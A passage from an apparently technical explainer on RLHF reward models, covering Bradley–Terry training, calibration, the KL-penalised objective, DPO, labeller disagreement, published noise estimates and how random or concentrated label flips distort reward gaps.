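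A comparison also doesn't record why the labeller preferred one response. When a labeller picks A over B in the moon-landing example, the loss falls if A's score rises relative to B's, whatever feature of the text the network uses to score them. The network might learn to reward accuracy, or instead brevity or a plain style. Other comparisons can distinguish these features, but only if the accurate response is also the longer or livelier one in enough of them.

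Lambert points out that the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the labeller's culture and the design of the labelling interface. A safe but unhelpful response can get the same score as a useful but slightly risky one, and the policy is trained only on that score.

### Accuracy

The simplest test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response a labeller preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Ouyang and colleagues used this test to check whether their reward models had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. This small drop suggests that most of what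 the models learned applied across the team, although everyone on it had passed the same screening.

Neither figure could get close to 100%, because the labellers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time. If the labellers are interchangeable, the best possible model would always predict the more popular response, and it would match an individual labeller's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The limit is 73% if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. OpenAI's reward models may therefore have been almost as accurate as possible, or more than ten percentage points below the limit.

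Anthropic's final reward model was less accurate at comparing better replies, which are the kind that training is meant to produce. It was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first round of data, 70% from the second and 67% from the third, and the replies improved with each round. To explain the drop, Bai and colleagues suggest that good replies may take more ability to tell apart, that there were fewer very good replies to learn from, and that two good replies tend to have similar scores.

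On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. A model fitted to many people's choices may average out some of their individual mistakes. However, the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

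### Calibration

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while its calibration also depends on the size of the gap. In a well-calibrated model, when one response scores 1.1 higher than another, labellers prefer it 75% of the time. Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged but make the model poorly calibrated, because the same pairs would have a gap of 2.2 and a predicted preference of 90%, while labellers' actual preference would still be 75%.

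Bai and colleagues grouped test comparisons by the gap between the two replies' scores and checked how often labellers had preferred the higher-scoring reply. For models trained only on helpfulness data, this rate matched the Bradley–Terry prediction very closely. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, labellers preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than the gap predicted.

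This matters because the score later serves as the reward. Bai and colleagues reason that if a policy reliably reaches a certain score, people like their labellers should prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate. They limit this claim to the range of scores they tested, and find that the prediction fails as training pushes scores much higher.

Later reward models can be calibrated after training. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on ordinary users' interactions with chatbots. Its developers used half of a test set to fit a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities, then checked the formula on the other half. On average, predicted and actual accuracy differed by less than three percentage points.

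A well-calibrated reward model still reproduces labellers' mistakes. If three quarters of labellers choose the moon-landing story with the false detail about Collins, a perfectly calibrated model will score that story 1.1 points higher than the other.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

Once the reward model is finished, the policy trains on its scores. Both companies used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to a certain prompt, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting policy. The policy's reward for producing y is

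r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second part penalises responses that have become more probable than they were at the start. The average of the logarithm in this formula over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The KL coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty, so a small β allows strong optimisation.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set β to 0.02, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set it to 0.001 (they call it λ). If a response becomes 100 times as probable as it was, the penalty is about 0.09 at OpenAI's setting and 0.005 at Anthropic's. A score gap of 0.09 corresponds to only about a 52% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might be "wholly unnecessary".

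Bai and colleagues also remark that there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward. They did so for simplicity, following earlier projects. A reward based on log-odds treats an improvement from terrible to poor the same as one from good to excellent, if labellers prefer the better response equally strongly in both cases. They expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the model's worst responses.

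OpenAI's objective has one more part. Reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in training on the original internet text, adding

γ × the average log-probability that the policy gives to pretraining text

with γ, the weight of this term, set to 27.8. They also tried to fix the problem by making the KL penalty stronger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even a β of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore the lost performance, and it greatly reduced the reward. Setting γ to 20 or more did restore it on the tests they examined. The KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which may explain why it gave less protection to other skills. Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text.

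### The best possible policy

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy, q, multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt. This result is older than RLHF for language models, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

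r(y) = β × log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Putting this expression for r(y) into the reward above makes π₀ cancel. Averaged over the policy's responses, the reward is then

β × log Z − β × (the KL divergence of π from q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The reward is therefore highest when π equals q.

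For example, suppose A and B are the only possible responses, they start out equally probable, and A's score is 1.1 higher because 75% of labellers prefer it.

| β | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | About 59,000 to 1 | 99.998% |
| 0.02 | About 7 × 10²³ to 1 | Practically 100% |

When β is 1, the policy gives each response as often as labellers prefer it. At smaller values, it almost always gives the more popular response, even though a quarter of the labellers preferred the other one. So 1/β measures optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. Training also multiplies the reward gap between two responses by 1/β when that gap comes from a labelling error.

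The formula describes the result of perfect training. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the resulting policy is usually less extreme than the one the formula describes. OpenAI's training, for instance, used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so the Bradley–Terry loss is not essential. A correct ranking is enough when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β.

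### Training without a separate reward model

Nobody can calculate q directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning approaches q by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids calculating Z.

They start from the rearranged formula, which expresses a response's score in terms of the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β × log Z is the same for each and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

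r(A) − r(B) = β × log(q(A)/π₀(A)) − β × log(q(B)/π₀(B))

The final step is to replace q with the policy under training, π, and put this gap into the reward-model loss. For one comparison, the result is

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β × log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

The DPO loss is the earlier loss with β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the score. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, and a response's implied score depends on how much more probable it has become since training began. Lambert summarises DPO as combining reward-model training and reinforcement learning into one step.

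Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution still lets the policy represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. In practice the two methods can give different results, because DPO trains only on responses already in the dataset, while reinforcement learning repeatedly samples new ones and can use prompts that nobody has labelled.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, using two sets of human comparisons, one of which was Stiennon and colleagues' data on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO. When people compared the two models' summaries, they chose the DPO model's 58% of the time.

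The other set was Anthropic's hh-rlhf, where DPO's replies did about as well as the best of 128 samples, as chosen by a reward model. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker here because the researchers tried only one PPO model, released by others, and it did no better than Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model to which they applied DPO.

DPO was much easier to run than PPO, which helped it spread. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. It took them until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to much further research.

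Label errors affect DPO in the same way as they affect a reward model. Each comparison makes the recorded winner more probable relative to the recorded loser, with a weight equal to the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the opposite choice. If those scores give A a 95% chance of being preferred, a correct label has a weight of 0.05, while a mistaken click on B has a weight of 0.95. Developers also have no finished reward model to test for faults before the policy starts to change. They can check the implied scores against new comparisons, but only after the labels have altered the policy.

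A wrong label can affect training twice. DPO needs a starting policy that produces responses like those in the dataset, and none was available for Anthropic's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues therefore first trained a model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO to the same comparisons. If a labeller had chosen the worse reply, the model was trained first to imitate it and then to favour it over the better one.

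## Is disagreement between labellers error?

Two people who judge the same pair of responses often choose differently. One of them may be wrong, but they may also differ because the request is unclear, because they want different things, or because they have no real preference. If every pair has a right answer, developers can treat disagreement as noise that more data will average out. But more labels do not remove differences in what people want, and training on those labels still teaches the model to favour one response, which may not be the one most people would have put first.

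### What the agreement rates compare

| Project | Comparison between | Agreement | Implied error rate (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT | Unscreened labellers who produced no training data | 77.3% | 13% |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Researchers | 73% | 16% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers and labellers | About 63% | 25% |

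Two labellers who chose at random would agree half the time, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. The four groups can't be ranked by skill from these rates, because agreement also depends on which responses the labellers compared. Almost everyone will prefer a good response to gibberish, but two responses from the same model can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's figure is also the only one that compares people in different roles, and it comes from the small sample that the company's researchers suspected was unrepresentative.

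Unexpectedly, the labellers OpenAI had screened agreed with one another less often than the unscreened group did. The difference is larger than the margins of error, which are about 1.5 percentage points on each figure. Labellers can agree because they share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, so the unscreened group's higher agreement doesn't show that it was more accurate.

### From agreement to error

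The last column of the table assumes that each comparison has a right answer, that every labeller has the same probability e of recording the wrong one, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving this for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate of 72.6%, e is about 16%. Two labellers would both be right on 70% of comparisons, both be wrong on just under 3%, and disagree on the remaining 27%.

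The assumption of equal error rates is least plausible for Anthropic, where the researchers had designed the task. If the researchers never made a mistake, an agreement rate of 63% would mean that the labellers were wrong 37% of the time, rather than the 25% implied by equal error rates.

Mistakes are not always independent either. Labellers who all miss the error about Michael Collins will agree on the wrong response. Suppose one comparison in ten misleads everybody. Labellers agree on all of those, so for the overall agreement rate to be 72.6%, each must err on about 19% of the rest. In total, 27% of the labels would be wrong, compared with the 16% that the formula gives.

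The assumption that every comparison has a right answer matters most. Suppose that labellers split evenly on half of the comparisons and agree 95% of the time on the other half. Overall agreement is again about 72.6%, and the error rate on the half where they mostly agree is about 2.5%. If the evenly split comparisons have no right answer, just over 1% of all labels are mistakes, but if they do have right answers and the labellers are guessing, the same agreement rate means that 26% are mistakes.

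### Four reasons to disagree

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors from what they call human label variation. Errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and better training or design can reduce them. Variation comes from real ambiguity and from differences between people. They argue that datasets should preserve this variation, but accept that it is hard to tell apart from error in practice.

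One way to try is to ask the same labeller again. In the moon-landing example, four different causes could lead a labeller to pick B, the livelier story with the false detail:

| Cause | What happened | Likely result of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The labeller preferred A but clicked B | A |
| An unclear task | The labeller thought the parent wanted a bedtime story, not an explanation | B, until someone clarifies the request |
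| Different values | The labeller cares more about a child's enjoyment than about every detail | B, even after clarification |
| No stable preference | Both responses seemed fine and the labeller had to pick one | Either |

A single label looks the same in all four cases, and Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets either have one labeller per item or merge several labels into one.

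### What labellers disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of responses. In MultiPref (10,000 pairs), four labellers each chose a response or declared a tie, and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), three to five labellers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the complete labels.

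A pair counted as divergent if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless every labeller chose a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one labeller.

Random mistakes could account for the 39%, because one dissenter is enough to make a pair divergent. If four labellers had to choose a side and each erred independently on 12% of pairs, they would disagree on about 40% of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of divergent pairs to look for causes. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and one pair could belong to several.

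| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
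| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than labellers' errors. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The table does not support a claim that precise. Its last row counts faults in the responses, which labellers may have missed or noticed and considered minor. None of the ten categories covers labellers' slips, so a misclick on a pair whose responses differ in length could be counted under "length".

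The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, and only for pairs on which labellers had disagreed. Many pairs on which labellers agree must also differ in length or format, so finding such a difference does not prove that it caused the disagreement. To test the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the exact set of causes was just under 0.6. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

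A separate experiment gives better evidence that the disagreement is not all random. The researchers trained reward models to predict the spread of opinions about each response as well as the average. Given one strongly divisive pair and one on which labellers agreed, the better models identified the divisive one 58% to 65% of the time. If disagreement came only from mistakes that were equally likely on every pair, the text would offer no clue and the rate would be 50%. The effect is modest, and mistakes could also produce it if they are more common on difficult pairs.

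Ordinary reward models did no better than guessing at finding the pairs of answers that divide labellers. Zhang and colleagues tested several models, including two large public ones, and treated a small gap between two scores as a sign of disagreement. This method succeeded 40% to 49% of the time. Training on every labeller's answer instead of the majority's did not help. A policy trained on these scores therefore gets about as much reward for taking one side of a divisive question as for giving an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

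### Answers without a stable preference

Zhang and colleagues assume that labellers who disagree hold real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), drawing on survey research going back to Converse. He found in 1964 that people asked about several political issues at different times often gave answers nearly unrelated to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion but to have answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so describing a treatment as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate" changes their choices.

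The researchers looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One labeller scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement failures, such as not reading the response, and considered one a real but unsettled opinion.

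These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because they were all chosen for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people can have preferences about. They reasoned that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes. But labellers gave their scores during longer conversations, and the context may have made a greeting seem more or less suitable. Scores can also drift while choices stay the same, since someone who scores generously one day and harshly the next may still prefer the same response when comparing two side by side.

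In the paper's main estimate, PRISM's labellers were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts, or 20%, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool gives 55%. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response. In the others, the labeller may have given different scores because the responses differed.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In about one case in six, a labeller's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The results for two of the pairs have different implications:

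- Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65. The wording moved the whole group, and averaging over more labellers would not correct that.
- Two questions about finding weaknesses in software received averages of 48 and 49, although 22% of labellers gave ratings more than 30 points apart. These inconsistencies largely cancelled out.

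A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two reactor requests differ slightly. One is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which may have sounded less reckless.

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here "inconsistent" has a different meaning. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each labeller and theme, they calculated

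inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that labeller's ratings

The prompts within a theme differ. A labeller who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 will tend to have a high ratio, even if both ratings are reasonable. A labeller who rates every privacy question at about 80 will have a low ratio.

The researchers then divided the labellers at the median ratio, so "removing" the inconsistent ones meant dropping half of the group. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five labellers and took the majority view, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the headline figure comes from this sum, it combines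 two separate experiments, and removing the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would probably have happened with any random half, because the verdict on a prompt rated near 50 can easily change with the choice of labellers.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But the study has no independent standard of harm to show which half was right, and part of the link could arise because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their data also suggest that most labellers were not answering at random, since ratings within a theme varied clearly less than random sets did.

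Many of these problems would go unnoticed in ordinary preference data, where the same person seldom judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even repeating questions can't reveal every problem. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each will be consistent even though they are answering different questions.

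### Published noise estimates

Some papers give a single figure for the noise in a public dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 39% for Anthropic's hh-rlhf and under 4% for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset from the makers of HelpSteer2.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
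| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, rated by people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, rated by people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, rated by AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| hh-rlhf | People's choices between two replies | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People's preferences between two texts | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a software package that searches for labels that may be wrong. It compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that label, and flags it if the classifier confidently predicts a different label. The 39% is the share of labels flagged this way, and nobody checked whether the label or the classifier was right.

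Comparison datasets raise a further problem, because Pan and colleagues work with models that judge one response at a time, without seeing the alternative. The 321,600 samples from hh-rlhf are about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset, so each comparison apparently became two samples, with the winner marked as good and the loser as bad. This turns a relative judgement into an absolute one. A classifier's output may then differ from the "good" label on one of the many harmful winners that Chehbouni and colleagues found, although the labeller made no mistake.

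A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that labellers never make mistakes and that each comparison pairs two responses drawn at random from the whole range of quality. A response that is better than 70% of the others wins 70% of the time. A judge who sees only that response should predict a win, and a correct label will contradict that prediction 30% of the time. Averaged over all levels of quality, correct labels contradict the best possible judge on 25% of samples. Two replies to the same message are often similar in quality, which pushes the figure towards 50%. Cleanlab counts only confident contradictions, so its estimate may differ from this calculation, but it can be high even when there are no labelling errors.

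The table fits this explanation, since the three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single responses and the two with high estimates contain comparisons. The difference between hh-rlhf and HelpSteer may therefore come more from the form of the labels than from how careful the labellers were. The 39% is also close to the 37% error rate that Anthropic's agreement figure would imply if its researchers were never wrong, but the two numbers measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other.

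A low estimate can be misleading too. If labellers share a habit, such as preferring replies with broken web links, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the habit and will not flag the resulting labels as errors. Labellers can also disagree in a dataset with a low estimate, as they did on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2. Pan and colleagues nonetheless treat the three datasets with low estimates as nearly clean and add artificial errors to them to test their method.

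### What averaging does to real differences

When labellers want different things, a developer has to combine their answers, commonly by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. If 60% of labellers prefer A to B, training on all their answers leads to a score gap of about 0.4. After a vote, the only recorded label is a win for A, and training widens the gap as if everyone had agreed.

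Averaging ratings also hides disagreement. A response that five people score 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2.6, and so does one that they score 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, even though they disagree sharply about the first and all find the second mediocre. HelpSteer2 at first gave only average scores, as Xu and colleagues note, but a later update added the individual ones.

When each pair has only one label, a majority vote is impossible, and training averages the labels across many similar comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the result. It uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a labeller's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Hidden context can be the labeller's identity, a passing mood or the day of the week.

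In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income users prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users and the rest prefer responses that mention it, the reward model will score responses without it 1.4 points higher. Leaving it out is a small improvement for most users and a serious loss for the others, but the comparisons record only how many people preferred each response, not how much it mattered to them.

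Hidden context can also come from the labelling task. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a reply that refuses a request may lose in the helpfulness set and win in the harmlessness set, even when every labeller follows the instructions correctly. If a developer trains one reward model on both sets without marking which instructions each labeller followed, the labels seem to conflict.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure best known from voting. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other responses.

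Training settles at scores where each response's predicted wins, summed over its opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins increase with a response's score, so a response with more actual wins must end up with a higher score.

Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With every pair compared equally often, the results are:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
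|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −0.93 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority of people rank A first. The fitted scores imply that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%. More data would not help, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three results. With OpenAI's KL coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would be about four million times as likely to produce B as A if the two had started out equally probable.

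B could be a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Whether it is depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the minority would rate B at 10 out of 10 and A at 0, and the majority would rate A at 10. If the majority would give B a 9, B has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. If they would give B only a 2, A does, 6 against 5.2. The rankings are the same in both cases, so comparisons cannot distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings would learn the average, although people find it hard to give such ratings consistently.

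Which response the reward model favours can also depend on which responses the developer samples, even if nobody's preferences change. Without C, the only comparison would be between A and B, and A would win it 60% to 40%. C is nobody's first choice, but including it moves B ahead of A because B beats C more often than A does.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and pairs chosen uniformly at random. Real projects meet these conditions only roughly. OpenAI's rankings compare every pair within a set of responses, apart from ties, but Anthropic's labellers saw only two replies at a time. In the later rounds, those replies came from models already tuned to score well. A real reward model also estimates most scores by generalising from other text. With these differences, the scores may not follow the Borda order exactly.

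Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from the link with voting that labellers may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who favour A could claim to rank the responses A, C, B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. All of this group's labels comparing B and C would be false, but the reward model would give its highest score to the response the group prefers.

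## What does random mislabelling do to the reward?

If slips such as misclicks are equally likely on every comparison, they shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. With enough labels, the model still ranks the responses in the same order. But if mistakes are concentrated on one kind of comparison, such as questions few labellers can check, the model may learn to prefer the worse response in those cases.

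### One flip rate for every comparison

Let P be the proportion of labellers who really prefer response A to response B, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. The dataset shows a win for A in two cases. Either a labeller prefers A and the label stays as it is, which has probability (1 − ε)P, or a labeller prefers B and the label flips, which has probability ε(1 − P). Adding the two gives

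recorded preference for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Suppose that 90% of labellers prefer A and one label in five flips. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. The score gap, which is the logarithm of the odds, falls from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(74/26) = 1.05. Even if every labeller prefers A, only 80% of the labels will favour A, so the gap cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

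| True preference for A | True gap | Gap at ε = 0.1 | Gap at ε = 0.2 | Gap at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes but assumes that they become very rare when one response is much better than the other, which need not be true of misclicks. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which makes ε 0.05 and limits the predicted preferences to between 5% and 95%. Because their formula already accounts for some wrong labels on the clearest pairs, those labels do not pull the scores together. The loss that both 2022 projects used does not include a constant error rate.

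### Why the order survives while the gaps shrink

Subtracting 50% from both sides of the formula gives

recorded preference − 50% = (1 − 2ε) × (P − 50%)

When ε is below 0.5, mislabelling shrinks a majority for A but does not reverse it. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 mislabelling reverses the majority.

With three or more responses, flips also make the gaps between scores inconsistent. If 90% of labellers prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the true gap between A and C is 4.39. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded gaps for the first two pairs add up to 2.09, but the labels comparing A with C directly give only 1.34. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so training produces scores that fit them only approximately. The order of the responses is still preserved if every pair appears equally often, because the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count (their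 average share of wins), and flips shrink every average's distance from 50% by the same factor.

Smaller gaps matter because the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, does not shrink with them. If A and B start out equally probable and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, perfect training on a gap of 2.20 makes the policy 81 times as likely to give A as B, while a gap of 1.05 makes it only about 8 times as likely. A developer could restore the 81-to-1 odds by lowering β to about 0.24, but flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the same change would make the policy's preference too strong where the two responses are close in reward. At OpenAI's β of 0.02, the smaller gap makes little difference, because perfect training on either gap would make A practically certain.

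### The cost in labels

All of this assumes enough labels to measure the recorded preference accurately. Flipped labels move that preference closer to 50%, where sampling error can more easily hide which response labellers prefer.

When a pair divides labellers almost evenly, random mislabelling at rate ε multiplies the majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so developers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be as sure of the winner as they would be without mislabelling. The last column below gives the number of labels needed for a lead of two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when 55% of people prefer A.

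| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips | Labels for a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 625 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | About 1,100 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 10,000 |

Nobody collects 400 labels for one pair, but a reward model pools similar comparisons, so these figures apply to all the comparisons that bear on some distinction, such as whether a short correct answer is better than a long correct one. Under the simplest assumptions, the agreement between OpenAI's labellers implies a 16% error rate. At that rate, fine distinctions would need just over twice as many labels as they would without errors. Clear preferences need far fewer labels. With a flip rate of 0.2, about 14 are enough to establish a 90% preference by the same standard.

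### When errors gather on hard comparisons

A misclick may be equally likely on any pair, but an error caused by not knowing medicine is more likely on a medical question. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula above but gives each comparison its own flip rate. The guarantee about order then holds only for comparisons whose flip rate is below 50%.

Suppose that 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, as in the first example, but the errors are spread unevenly. The flip rate is 10% on four fifths of the comparisons and 60% on the remaining fifth, which need specialist knowledge. If well-informed people would prefer A 90% of the time in both groups, the labels favour A 82% of the time on the ordinary comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 1.52. On the specialist comparisons they favour A only 42% of the time, which gives a gap of −0.32, so the reward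 model scores the worse response higher. This error is systematic, and more labels from the same people would only strengthen the evidence for the reversed preference.

Pan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the training loss. The average loss for an item adds its loss against the correct label to its loss against the wrong one, each weighted by the probability of getting that label. When errors are common enough, the wrong-label term dominates, and training moves the score in the wrong direction.

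If some kinds of comparison are mislabelled more often than others, the reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order, even if no flip rate reaches 50%. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer an accurate account of how two drugs interact to an inaccurate one, but the facts are hard to check and 40% of these labels flip. The recorded preference is then 58%, which gives a reward gap of 0.32 in log-odds. Suppose also that 75% prefer a neatly formatted answer to a plain one, and that only 5% of these labels flip because formatting is easy to see. That gap is 0.97. With the true gaps, 2.20 and 1.10, an accurate plain answer would score higher than an inaccurate neat one. A reward model that adds up the recorded gaps scores the inaccurate answer higher by 0.65. Direct comparisons between the two kinds of answer could correct this, but only if the dataset has enough of them and labellers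 judge them correctly.

### Flipping labels on purpose

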